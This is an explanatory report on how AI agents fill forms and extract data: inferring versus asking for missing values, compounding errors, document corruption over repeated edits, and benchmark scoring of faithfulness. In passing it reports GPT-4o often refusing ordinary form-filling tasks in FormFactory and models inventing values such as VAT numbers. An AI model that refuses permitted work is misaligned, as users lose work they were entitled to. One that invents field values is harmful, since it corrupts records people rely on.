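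Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 invented details clearly less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, when both were tested on user conversations in which older Claude models had made up facts, citations, function arguments or other details. Each model answered every conversation five times. The comparison leaves out cases where a model asked a question or used a tool earlier than the original model had, so a change in those habits could have affected the result.

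## When should an agent leave a field blank, ask, or infer?

An agent can sometimes derive a missing value from other information in the source. The supplier's record doesn't name the bank's country, but every IBAN starts with the code of the country where the bank holds the account. This one starts with GB, so an agent can derive "United Kingdom" as the bank's country. The same IBAN contains the sort code 12-34-56 and the account number 98765432, which British banks use for domestic payments.

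The supplier's own country is less certain. The bank account and the London phone number suggest the United Kingdom, but an Irish company can have both, as well as a name ending in "Ltd". "United Kingdom" is therefore a likely guess in this field, although it is a derived value in the other field.

A default is a value the form's owner has chosen for cases where the source gives none. An agent that enters GBP is following an instruction if the owner has said that amounts are in pounds unless a supplier says otherwise, but it is guessing if it picks pounds because most British suppliers use them.

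| Kind of value | Example for the supplier | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Derived value | Bank's country: United Kingdom | The IBAN and a fixed rule for reading it |
| Default | Currency: GBP | An instruction from the form's owner |
| Likely guess | Supplier's country: United Kingdom | Clues that usually point to the right answer |
| Invented value | VAT number: GB and nine made-up digits | Nothing |

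### Three conventions for missing values

Researchers who test agents disagree about which of these values to accept. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) applies the strictest rule. The benchmark contains 109 human-written conversations between a user and an agent that can call functions for tasks such as booking travel. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges the arguments of each call. It is instructed to count a value as hallucinated unless the conversation explicitly mentions it, and the instructions give the example of an airport code that nobody stated.

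Under this rule, an agent that turns "Heathrow" into LHR gets the same mark as one that picks an airport at random. The code follows from "Heathrow", but LHR would be a guess if the user had said only "London", which has several airports.

The people who wrote the conversations also wrote the correct function calls, but the judge accepted only 83.1% of the arguments in those calls. Among the rest, the paper does not separate sensible derivations from mistakes by the judge or the writers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among the models at 72.4%, about 11 points below the human-written calls. Because the judge also rejected arguments in the human-written calls, the remaining 27.6% overstates how often the model invented values.

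*C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent, generated its correct answers using instructions that let an agent infer a city's approximate coordinates, a country's standard code from its name, and a date from today's date. The agent has to ask for product IDs and for the rest of an incomplete value, such as an internet address that breaks off after "192.22".

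The model also has to ask for timestamps, which express a time as a single number. A timestamp can be calculated from a date and time with simple arithmetic, but the instructions are based on the assumption that the model can't do this. An agent that can run code can, so whether an agent should derive a value or ask for it depends on the agent's abilities as well as on the source.

*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, uses placeholders instead. Models fill in schemas from about 1,800 images, including documents, charts and screenshots. If a model can't find a required value and the schema doesn't allow null, it must enter the schema's default or, if there is none, a standard substitute. The substitute is "#" for text, 0 for a number, false for a true-or-false field, 1970-01-01 for a date and the first option for a closed list.

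The same instructions tell the model never to hallucinate values. Feng and colleagues also applied these rules when they produced the correct answers, so a model can get credit for an entry that the judge in CONFETTI would presumably reject.

### What each convention does to a database

A placeholder does little harm if everyone who uses the data recognises it, as they would "#" in place of a company name. But some fields reject obvious placeholders, and the instructions in SO-Bench then call for the shortest entry that the field accepts. A VAT number field that accepts only GB followed by nine digits would get something like GB000000000. A search for suppliers without a VAT number would then miss that supplier, and software that looks for duplicates could merge it with every other supplier that has the same placeholder.

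Other placeholders look like real answers. The agent enters "yes" for VAT registration if the menu lists "yes" first, but "false" if the same question is a true-or-false field. If the field for number of employees has a minimum of 1, the agent would record one employee for every supplier that gave no figure.

Placeholders also distort calculations. If 90 invoices average £200 and an agent enters 0 for ten more whose amounts are missing, the average falls to £180. Leaving the field null avoids this problem because databases normally leave nulls out of an average.

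The strict convention in CONFETTI would leave more blanks in a database. Users could trace every entry to the source, but they would have to look up codes that the agent could have worked out. Allowing derived values fills these gaps, but users can then no longer tell which entries appeared in the source. A database can avoid both drawbacks by storing a status next to each value, such as "stated", "derived", "default" or "unknown".

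### The cost of asking and the cost of being wrong

An agent that lacks a value can compare what it would cost to infer it and to ask for it. Let *p* be the probability that the inferred value is right, *C_w* the cost of a wrong value, and *C_a* the cost of a question, including the user's time and any delay. An inferred value is wrong with probability *1 − p*, so inferring costs *(1 − p)·C_w* on average. Asking costs *C_a*, assuming that the user gives the right answer. Inferring is therefore cheaper only if

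*(1 − p)·C_w < C_a*, which is the same as *p > 1 − C_a/C_w*.

If a wrong value is 50 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should infer only when it is more than 98% likely to be right. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is zero, so asking is never worthwhile.

Leaving the field blank is a third option, but someone may have to find the value later, or the form may not go through. The table applies the comparison to four fields, using made-up numbers.

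| Field | Chance that the inferred value is right | Cost of a wrong value | Average cost of inferring | Cost of asking | Cost of a blank | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT number | Practically 0% | 50 | 50 | 1 | 5 | Ask |
| Supplier's country | 97% | 50 | 1.5 | 1 | 5 | Ask |
| Bank's country | 99.9% | 50 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | Infer |
| Language for newsletters | 95% | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | Infer |

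The agent should ask about the supplier's country even though its guess is very probably right. It is less sure about the newsletter language, but a mistake there would do so little harm that it needs only 50% confidence to fill in the field without asking.

When nobody is available to answer questions, such as overnight, an agent has to either infer a value or leave the field blank. If an error is ten times as bad as a blank, the agent should infer a value only when it is at least 90% sure of it. By that rule, it should fill in the supplier's country and leave the VAT number empty.

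Users can also give wrong answers. If they are right 99% of the time, the average penalty for asking rises from 1 to 1.5, and the threshold for inferring drops from 98% to 97%. Grouping questions raises the threshold. If five questions in one message carry a total penalty of 1, each carries 0.2, and the agent should infer only above 99.6%. The penalty per record can be lower still when one answer, such as the date order a supplier uses, settles many records.

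### Whether the agent knows how sure it is

This rule works well only if the agent estimates *p* accurately. Suppose each wrong value counts as a loss of 50 and each question as a loss of 1. If the agent estimates that each of 100 values has a 99% chance of being right, it infers them all, with an expected total loss of 50. If only 90 are right, the actual loss is 500, compared with 100 for asking about every value.

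High thresholds are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an agent is right more than 98% of the time, a tester would need to see about 150 correct values in a row. The test would also have to use the real form, because a model's confidence may depend on the format of the answer. In the PhantomFill study, the format affected how often GPT-5.5 reported that information was missing.

An organisation can rely less on the agent's own estimate by setting a rule for each field in advance. It could tell the agent to always ask for a missing VAT number, take the bank's country from the IBAN, and use the stated default for the currency. The instructions behind C³-Bench work this way, because they specify types of value and do not mention levels of confidence.

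### Missing arguments in Claude's tool calls

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* states that when a request lacks a required argument, Claude Opus is "much more likely" to notice and ask for it. Claude Sonnet might ask, especially if the prompt tells it to think first, but it might also infer a value. In Anthropic's example, a user asks "What's the weather?" and the model requests the weather for New York in Fahrenheit.

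By the cost rule, New York would be a poor guess even though a wrong city does little harm in a forecast, because the user could be anywhere and New York is unlikely to be right. The user would probably notice the mistake when the forecast arrived, but might never see a wrong city in a customer record.

Anthropic warns that it can't guarantee a model will ask for missing information, particularly when the request is ambiguous or the model is less capable. It gives no figures for how often models ask, so a developer who relies on Opus to do so still has to test it.

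Developers can also prevent the model from asking. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a setting that forces Claude to call a particular tool, or at least one of those available. Claude then skips its thinking step and writes no text before the tool call, even if the user explicitly asks for an explanation.

Anthropic does not discuss missing arguments in this context, but the setting probably makes guessing more common. A model that has to call the registration tool can't ask for the VAT number first. It also can't think before the call, and thinking makes Sonnet more likely to ask.

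Several of Anthropic's newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, return an error if a request forces them to call a tool, while Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 accept such requests. For the models that reject them, Anthropic recommends letting the model decide whether to call a tool and enforcing the schema when it does. The model can then still reply with a question.

If a model supports forced tool calls, a developer could require it to call any of the available tools and include one that asks the user a question. The system that generated the data for C³-Bench had such a tool.

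A tool's description is a natural place to explain when to use a default and when to ask. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with and without descriptions of the arguments. Removing the descriptions lowered the share of tasks completed from 62.0% to 54.9% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 64.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o. The study did not examine whether better descriptions lead agents to ask more often.

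### Tests of when agents ask

C³-Bench includes tasks in which the agent has to get missing information from the user before it calls a tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the most accurate model overall, got 52% of these tasks right, compared with 95% of those that needed only a conversational reply. GPT-4.1 got 34% right and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro 9%. An agent can ask the right question and still fail by making the wrong tool call, so these figures do not show how often the models failed to ask.

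The same team's *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave similar results. On tasks where the agent had to ask a question, success ranged from 0% for Llama 3.3 70B to 45.7% for OpenAI's o1. The two benchmarks share their rules for asking and much of their design, so the second adds little independent evidence.

Yu and colleagues also found that made-up argument values accounted for 5% of o1's errors and 8% of GPT-4o's, while most of the rest involved the tools themselves. These shares may understate the problem, because the researchers do not explain how they classified calls that the agent made when it should have asked.

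Agents also ask for information they already have. Yu and colleagues list this among the common failures in C³-Bench. For example, a user asks about the weather in New York and then says, "How about traffic conditions?" The agent should understand that the second question is also about New York, but some agents ask which city the user means. In form filling, an agent might ask for a company number that appears on the second page of the source document.

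Alkhouli and colleagues found that some models, especially Llama 3.1 70B, called functions when they should have asked for information or reported something to the user. Models also made the opposite mistake, asking questions or giving information when they should have called a function. The balance between the two kinds of mistake is uncertain because the researchers used another language model to classify the replies, and it tended to assign too many labels.

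An agent that always asks would get a perfect score on a test containing only incomplete requests. A fair test would mix complete and incomplete supplier records, with a penalty of *C_a* for each question and *C_w* for each wrong value. It would also need to test current agents, since the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier.

Agents seem to recover more easily from a tool call with an empty argument than from one with a wrong value. Xiong and colleagues took records of agents partway through a task, added a faulty tool call and measured how often the agents still finished. Wrong values lowered the completion rate more than empty arguments did for all nine models, with average drops of 11.7 and 6.6 percentage points respectively. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o (2.4 against 2.2 points) but large for Qwen2.5-72B (13.0 against 0.2).

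The researchers planted these errors themselves, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would ask or guess if a user left something out. They found that agents tended to accept the result of a call with a wrong value and carry on. An empty argument often produces an error message that prompts the agent to try again, but a wrong value may not.

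## How do errors add up over whole forms, long lists and repeated handling?

If an agent gets 99% of fields right and its errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one field doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, it gets a 27-field form entirely right only 76% of the time. The chance of getting all *n* fields right is then *pⁿ*, where *p* is the field accuracy.

| Field accuracy | Form of 7 fields | Form of 27 fields | Form of 100 fields |
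|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 6% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 70% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 93% | 76% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

The supplier's form has seven fields, so an agent that gets 99% of fields right would make at least one mistake on about one such form in 14. To complete 99% of 27-field forms without a mistake, it would need to get 99.96% of fields right, or make about one error in 2,700 fields.

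Real errors are often not independent. Suppose an agent fills in 1,000 forms of 27 fields each and gets 270 fields wrong, which is a field accuracy of 99%. If all the errors are invented VAT numbers, one on each of 270 forms, 73% of the forms are fully correct. If the agent instead got all 27 fields wrong on ten forms by entering the whole record one row too low, 99% are fully correct. Any other pattern of 270 errors gives a result between those two. Independent errors would leave 76% of the forms fully correct, which is close to the worst case.

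### Perfect forms and very bad ones

In *CRAFT*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on FormFillBench, a set of 327 spreadsheet forms. For 200 forms, a written instruction supplies the values but does not say which cells they belong in. For the other 127, the agent has to find the values in about five supporting files, such as emails, tables and notes. A field counts as right only if the agent puts the right value in the right cell, although a date may be in a different format.

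CRAFT, which the researchers built themselves, was the best of the 12 systems. They ran it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite-Preview, a light and inexpensive model, and repeated the test with GPT-5.4 mini. The last column of the table is calculated from the field accuracy and the average number of fields per form (27.5 with an instruction and 18 with several files).

| Model and source of the values | Field accuracy | Whole-form accuracy | Whole-form accuracy if errors were independent |
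|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, written instruction | 59.68% | 15.5% | under 0.0001% |
| Gemini, several files | 66.52% | 43.31% | 0.06% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, written instruction | 41.57% | 9.5% | under 0.0001% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, several files | 60.66% | 9.45% | 0.01% |

With Gemini, CRAFT correctly completed 31 of the 200 forms in one group and 55 of the 127 in the other. If its errors had been independent, it would probably not have completed any form correctly, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain forms.

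Differences in form length explain only part of this. Short forms are easier to get entirely right, but if errors were independent, more than half of the forms would need to have three fields or fewer for 55 of the 127 to be perfect.

Accuracy also depends on a form's layout. CRAFT averaged 97% field accuracy on forms where nearly every label is to the left of its box, but 59% on forms that repeat similar sections. In a pilot study, Gu and colleagues found that a badly filled form often had several errors in neighbouring cells, and that the errors appeared in different places when they ran the same system again.

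Because the errors cluster, each faulty form tends to contain many. If perfect and imperfect forms have the same average length, CRAFT with Gemini got about 59% of the fields wrong in the multi-file forms that contained errors. A reviewer would probably notice such a form at a glance. With GPT-5.4 mini, the same calculation gives 43%, but over 90% of the forms had at least one error.

The two models differ by only six percentage points in field accuracy on these forms, yet one produced more than four times as many perfect forms. The two measures can also rank systems differently. Using Gemini on the multi-file forms, an agent built with OpenAI's Agents SDK had a higher field accuracy than one built with CrewAI (43.14% against 40.25%) but completed fewer forms correctly (16.54% against 18.90%). An organisation that has to correct or resubmit every faulty form needs to know the share of forms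 that are entirely correct.

Many of the errors were omissions. When the values came from a written instruction, CRAFT left blank 29% of the fields that should have been filled. About 3.5% of the fields it did fill should have stayed blank.

CRAFT owes much of its lead to a repair stage. After the agent fills in a first draft, a vision-language model compares pictures of the empty and completed forms, and a program checks whether any entry has overwritten a printed label. The system then restores damaged parts of the form, identifies the cells meant for entries, and refills only the suspicious region. On one order form for business cards, the agent had typed an account number over the printed words "Account Number". CRAFT restored the label and split the number among the separate boxes underneath, where it belonged.

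Without the repair stage, field accuracy on the multi-file forms fell from 66.52% to 24.96%. The drop is large, but Gu and colleagues did not measure how much scores vary between runs. The same light Gemini model also judged whether values matched. Because gross layout errors dominate, these results may not show how errors cluster in an agent that gets 99% of fields right and occasionally drops a digit.

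### Values in the wrong place

Models scored much lower on two benchmarks from June 2025, mainly because they could not find the fields. *FormGym* (Toles, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a picture of a printable form and a set of facts about a person. The model has to supply each piece of text and its position on the page. In a later version of the test, GPT-5 got an average of 1.2% of the fields right and Claude 4 got 4.5%.

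When the researchers told Claude 4 the position of every field, its average rose to 75.3%, so most of its failures came from misplacing values rather than choosing the wrong ones. Claude often put its text exactly halfway across the page, whatever the layout. It reached 23.0% with FieldFinder, a small model the researchers trained to locate a field from its name. A version of Claude that operated a photo editor through the screen scored 21.1% with a limit of five minutes per page.

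Misplaced values cause more errors on crowded forms. The benchmark includes ten car loan applications that average 89 fields a page. A value that misses its field there is likely to land in another, so one mistake leaves the first field empty and puts two answers in the other. Field accuracy then falls as forms get longer, so whole-form accuracy drops faster than the formula *pⁿ* predicts from results on short forms.

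Long forms are hard to complete even when the model is given the position of each field. With that help and up to five rounds to correct itself, Claude 4 got 90% of the fields on the loan applications right. If its errors were independent, it would complete about one form in 11,000 without a mistake. In a single round, it got 74% right when the applicant's details were in text, but only 49% when many of them were in an image of another loan application.

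*FormFactory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on web forms, including job applications and insurance claims. The models had to click at exact screen positions and type the values. Over whole forms, no model scored above 1.1% for clicks. Scores for values ranged from 11.3% for GPT-4o, which often refused the task, to 72.7% for Qwen-VL-Max.

The second score is generous because Li and colleagues counted a value as right if it appeared anywhere in the model's output, even if the model never entered it in the correct field. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 99.7% of dates right but only 52.6% of radio-button choices. Values also became less accurate as the number of fields increased.

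Both benchmarks used general models that had to give positions on a page as numbers, which their developers may not have trained them to do. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current agents that specialise in operating screens, and they don't apply to agents that set a field by its name. But agents in FormFillBench identify cells by address, such as "K20", and still write in the wrong ones. An agent has to work out which box belongs to which label, however it refers to the box.

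### Long lists of numbers

A long list raises the same problem as a form, but with hundreds of entries instead of a few dozen. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (January 2026), Haque, Gupta and colleagues gave eleven open models lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers, each with 28 digits, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. The models had to write a Python program that stored each number, exactly as given, in its own variable.

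A program then searched the output for each number, and an attempt counted as perfect if the program found them all. Each model made about 200 attempts at each length, half of them with a different wording of the task.

| Numbers in the list | Average share of numbers copied | Perfect runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.46% | 909 of 2,200 |
| 300 | 15.65% | 0 of 2,200 |
| 500 | 7.12% | 0 of 2,200 |

Compounding alone cannot produce such a sudden drop. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made no errors in any run with 100 numbers, which adds up to about 20,000 numbers. With 95% confidence, its error rate on those lists was at most about 0.015% per number. At that rate, it should have copied a list of 300 perfectly at least 95% of the time, but it never did. The longer lists must have made each number harder to copy or prevented the model from finishing.

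Haque and colleagues suspect a limit on output length but could not confirm it because they did not analyse the raw replies. Their published percentages support this explanation. The table shows the best run for each of six models as a count of numbers.

| Model | Most numbers copied from a list of 300 | Most numbers copied from a list of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 269 | 271 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 265 | 259 |
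| Llama 3.3 70B | 144 | 135 |
| Mistral Large | 62 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 61 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56 | 60 |

Each of these models stopped at nearly the same point whether the list had 300 numbers or 500, which a fixed limit on output would explain better than copying errors would. A limit near 60 numbers would also explain why the last three models never completed a list of 100. For the other five models, the counts for the two list lengths differ more.

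In 45% of the runs with 300 numbers and 57% of those with 500, the output contained none of the numbers. A cut-off cannot fully explain this, since a reply that ends too early should still contain the first few numbers. The models may have lost track of the task, or the software may have dropped part of a long prompt before the model received it. The paper does not give the context size, so we cannot tell what happened.

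The test therefore shows that these models, as the researchers ran them, were unreliable on long lists. It does not measure the rate of copying errors, and it includes no current commercial models. Those would probably do much better on varied digits, given their results on random strings in the tests by Guo and colleagues, but they could still have trouble with repetitive lists. A repeat of the test on newer models would have to record the length of every reply and why it ended, to separate copying errors from cut-offs.

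Whether splitting a long list into batches helps depends on what causes the errors. If every number has the same small risk of error, five batches of 100 contain as many errors on average as one list of 500. If the risk grows with length, or the output has a limit, batches help a lot. With batches, gpt-oss-120b would probably have gone from certain failure to almost certain success. Counting the entries also makes it easy to detect a missing end, but not a wrong digit in the middle.

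### Copies of copies

Errors also accumulate when a value passes through several systems. An agent might copy the supplier's details from an email into its notes, from the notes into a customer database, from there into a spreadsheet and finally into a registration form. If each copy preserves a value 99% of the time and no later copy repairs an earlier error, 96% of the values are still correct after all four copies. A form with 27 independent fields would then be entirely correct only 34% of the time, compared with 76% if the agent had filled it in directly from the email.

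Repeated copying can also hide where an error began. If an agent invents a VAT number in its notes on an email, then copies it into a spreadsheet and from there into a database, the spreadsheet and database will match. Finding the error requires checking them against the email.

### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studied repeated handling with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents from 52 fields of work, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. Most of the documents are only a few thousand tokens long.

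The researchers used pairs of edits that cancel each other, so they did not have to write out a correct answer for every edit. For example, a model splits a non-profit's accounts into one file per type of expense. In a new session, a model merges those files back into a single ledger, ordered by date. If there are no mistakes, the ledger has the same content as the original accounts. The researchers chained ten such round trips, or 20 edits, each starting from the output of the one before.

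A separate program for each kind of document compared the result with the original. The one for recipes, for example, compared the ingredients, steps and tips. It did not penalize writing 200 g as 0.2 kg, but heavily penalized changing 200 g of butter to 800 g. A score of 100 meant that all the content was preserved.

The researchers tested 19 models, which on average lost half of the content by the end. The best three lost about 25%. The table gives their scores, along with the final scores they would have had if every round trip had lowered the score by the same percentage as the first. A large failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

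| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Score after 20 edits at a constant rate of loss | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 55.2% |

The losses continued at a slower rate, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 when the researchers extended the test to 100 edits. Early scores also did not reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5 and 91.1, but finished at 48.3 and 64.1.

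The average loss was 25%, but the damage was uneven, as in FormFillBench. Large failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss, and many round trips left the document almost intact. Gemini had no large failure in 62% of its runs. Checking only a few edits could therefore miss the one that ruins the file.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept the entries but got them wrong. Counting the records in a customer database would reveal missing entries but not incorrect ones.

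Longer documents degraded more, and the gap widened with each edit. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing related files that the task did not require raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

### Tools, replies and plain copying

In the main test, the models had to write out the edited documents in full. Laban and colleagues also let four OpenAI models read and write files and run code. All four did slightly worse with these tools, even though a program can change one line and leave the rest of a file untouched. Their final scores fell by about six points on average, and GPT-5.4's fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

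One reason may be that the models often did not use the tools in a way that protects the text. GPT-5.4 made 49% of its edits by writing out a file itself and 45% by running code. GPT-4.1 used code for only 10%. With tools, the models also had to process two to five times as much input. The researchers had excluded tasks that a short program could complete, so the result is weak evidence about jobs such as moving a column from one spreadsheet to another.

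The paper attracted enough attention that the researchers published a clarification in May 2026, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. They add that their tools were simpler than those in commercial products, and that such products can reduce the damage with verification and field-specific software. This is plausible, but the post includes no measurements of those products. It also reports that Python code lost less than 1% of its content on average.

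Newer models may also do better. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o.

The edits in DELEGATE-52 are much harder than copying. A model that splits a ledger by type of expense has to classify every entry, and a model that merges the files has to sort the entries again. GPT-5.2 did more damage in tasks that involved splitting, merging or classification than in those that involved local changes to text. An agent that only copies fields from one system to another should therefore lose far less than 25% of its data in 20 steps. How much less is unknown, because the benchmark has no task in which the model only reproduces the document.

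## How can faithfulness to the source be measured?

To measure faithfulness, a tester compares each target field with the source value and checks that the field is empty if the source has no value for it. Field accuracy, the share of fields that are correct, gives every mistake the same weight. Two agents can therefore have the same accuracy even if one mostly leaves fields blank and the other mostly invents values.

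### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents each fill in 1,000 fields. The source holds a value for 800 of them and nothing for the other 200. The numbers in the table are made up.

| Measure | Cautious agent | Eager agent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, where the source has a value | 744 of 800 (93%) | 776 of 800 (97%) |
| Alteration rate | 8 of 800 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Omission rate | 48 of 800 (6%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
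| Share of empty fields that were filled | 4 of 200 (2%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Field accuracy | 940 of 1,000 (94%) | 940 of 1,000 (94%) |

Both agents make 60 mistakes. The cautious one leaves 48 gaps and enters 12 wrong values, while the eager one leaves 8 gaps and enters 52 wrong values. If a wrong value does ten times as much harm as a gap, the eager agent does about three times as much harm as the cautious one.

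Field accuracy also depends on how many fields are empty in the source. If half were empty, the cautious agent would score 95.5% and the eager agent 89.5%. If none were, the eager agent would score higher, at 97% to the cautious agent's 93%.

Tests that ignore empty fields therefore favour agents that fill in a value when they should leave the field blank. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark of data extraction, includes a set of receipts with correct answers for only four fields: company, date, address and total. The scoring ignores any value a model returns for another field, so inventing one does not lower the model's score. Usman instead used questions whose answers were not in the source, and reports a "Coerced Fabrication Rate" and an "Escape Utilization Rate".

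Recall is the share of source values a system finds, and precision is the share of its entries that are right. Real systems can score much higher on one than on the other. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes a language model that extracted details from reports of 202 studies for the drug company Roche. For two fields about anaesthetics, its recall was 100% and 99%, but its precision was only 73% and 72%, so more than a quarter of the entries in those fields were wrong.

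In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (2026), a small model extracted simulation settings from research papers. It found only 69.8% of the settings in the main fields, but 473 of its 475 entries had matching evidence in the text. The omissions still did harm because the study was meant to show how often scientists fail to report their settings, and every setting the model missed looked like one the scientists had left out.

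A misplacement, such as a company number in the VAT box, can count as both an omission and an invention. To recognise a misplacement, the tester has to check whether a wrong value belongs elsewhere in the same record.

### Two benchmarks called ExtractBench

Two benchmarks called ExtractBench, published by different companies in 2026, treat missing values differently. In Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, from February, each field in a model's output can hold a value, hold null or be absent. Leaving out a field that has a value in the source counts as an omission, and giving a value when the correct answer is null counts as a hallucination. Keeping null separate from absent helps distinguish a model that found no value from one that skipped the field or stopped early.

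LlamaIndex, which sells document extraction software, released *ExtractBench* in July. The benchmark scores a field that the model leaves out as if the model had written null. Every field with a single value counts towards both precision and recall, so an invented value or an omission lowers both. On a form without lists, precision, recall and F1 (the average of the two, which the benchmark reports) therefore all equal field accuracy. The cautious and eager agents would each score 94% on all three.

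With this method, precision and recall differ only for lists of records, where missing records lower recall and extra ones lower precision. The method is therefore good at detecting a list that ends too soon, but it cannot tell omitted data from invented data on an ordinary form.

Contextual AI tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 35 documents. Only 4.6% of the fields passed, but this figure is a poor measure of faithfulness because the model returned no valid output in 103 of 210 attempts, and every field in the document then counted as a failure. The causes included empty replies, stray commas and a 100-page limit on documents sent to Claude. No model produced valid output for the financial reports, which have a 369-field schema and made up 84% of the fields scored.

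In the valid outputs, 72.9% of the fields passed, but these outputs came mostly from the easier documents. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37% when the researchers turned on constrained decoding, partly because the providers' software rejected some of the schemas.

LlamaIndex tested 14 systems on 370 business documents in June and July 2026. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 93.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. Both could run code and check their work. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had to answer in one call, scored 79.8% overall, but only 27.9% on documents of more than 50 pages. Systems that did badly on long documents mostly left out whole records instead of misreading them. LlamaIndex's own product scored highest, at 95.6%, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

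On forms and other dense documents, Codex scored 95.4% and Claude Code 82.4%. The researchers say the characteristic failure on these documents is inventing values for blank fields, but the combined score does not show how much of the gap comes from invented values.

LlamaIndex's answer key may also contain errors. For real business documents other than the scanned forms, LlamaIndex ran several AI systems and provisionally accepted any value they all agreed on. If they all changed "Electrcal" to "Electrical", the benchmark could mark a faithful copy as wrong. This risk is smaller for the scanned forms, because people checked every field.

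### Forms filled with known values

In *VAREX*, Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026) wrote a different placeholder in each box of blank US government forms. A language model worked out what each box was for, and software then replaced the placeholders with realistic made-up values. The researchers therefore knew what each box contained without having to read it from the page. However, the language model sometimes gave a box the wrong name, and the researchers estimate that about 1.5% of the expected answers are still wrong.

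The benchmark has 1,777 forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 20 models, got 98.0% of the fields right from images and made no mistakes on 82.8% of the forms. GPT-4o got 94.8% of the fields right and made no mistakes on 64.3% of the forms. The median form has 11 fields. If errors were independent, a 2% error rate would leave about 80% of forms that length without mistakes. Gemini's result is close to that, so its errors do not seem to cluster as strongly as those on the spreadsheet forms in FormFillBench.

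Image resolution affected some models much more than others. Cutting it to a quarter lowered GPT-4o's field accuracy from 94.8% to 65.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 1.7 percentage points. An agent that works from reduced screenshots should therefore be tested on images of the same size.

Newer models have replaced all the models named here from the three benchmarks, so a retest would be useful. VAREX mainly tests whether a model can read ordinary values that are present, so a high score does not show that the model would preserve a misspelling or leave an empty box empty.

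### Choosing a comparison for each field

A tester who knows the correct value still has to decide how closely an entry must match it. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* sets this separately for each field. It can require an exact match for an identifier, allow a margin of 0.1% for an amount, or use a language model to check whether two names mean the same thing.

Each kind of leniency can hide an error. The benchmark's fuzzy text comparison accepts two strings that are at least 80% similar, based on the number of characters that have to change. "Johnson Electrical Ltd" has two more letters than "Jonson Electrcal Ltd", so the names are about 91% similar and the test would accept the correction it was supposed to detect. A 0.1% margin treats £1,249.50 and £1,250.40 as equal. That may be acceptable for a converted measurement, but an invoice total should match to the penny.

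LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* converts dates in common formats to year-month-day before comparing them. Its examples of dates with slashes put the month first, so anyone who reused those rules for British records, which put the day first, could mark a correct date as wrong.

For the supplier's record, the comparisons could be as follows.

| Field | Comparison | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name | Every character | Jonson Electrcal Ltd | Johnson Electrical Ltd |
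| Company number | Every character, as text | 00447710 | 447710 |
| Order reference | Every character, as text | 7700700070 | 770070070 |
| Date | Same calendar day, with the source's order known | 2026-04-03 | 2026-03-04 |
| Phone | Same number in international form | +44 20 7946 0018 | +44 020 7946 0018 |
| IBAN | Every character except spaces | GB82WEST12345698765432 | GB82WEST12345678765432 |
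| VAT number | Empty or null | null | GB000000000 |

If the form requires a particular format, the tester can score the format separately from the value. An agent that enters "3 April 2026" in a field that requires the year first has kept the right date but used the wrong format.

### The price of lenient matching

In *mu-bench*, Li and Ray (2026) measured how many real errors lenient matching can miss. Their benchmark contains 4,270 utterances from phone calls in which people gave names, email addresses and codes to an AI banking agent. Speech recognition systems transcribed the calls, and native speakers rated 1,847 of the transcripts and found significant errors in 263.

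A character-by-character comparison of the transcripts with the correct text would count "52" and "fifty-two" as different, although both are acceptable. Li and Ray therefore had a language model rewrite each transcript in the style of the correct text before comparing them. Their figures imply that this cut false alarms from about 1,140 to about 290. But in 12 of the 263 transcripts with significant errors, the model corrected the error while rewriting, so the comparison missed it.

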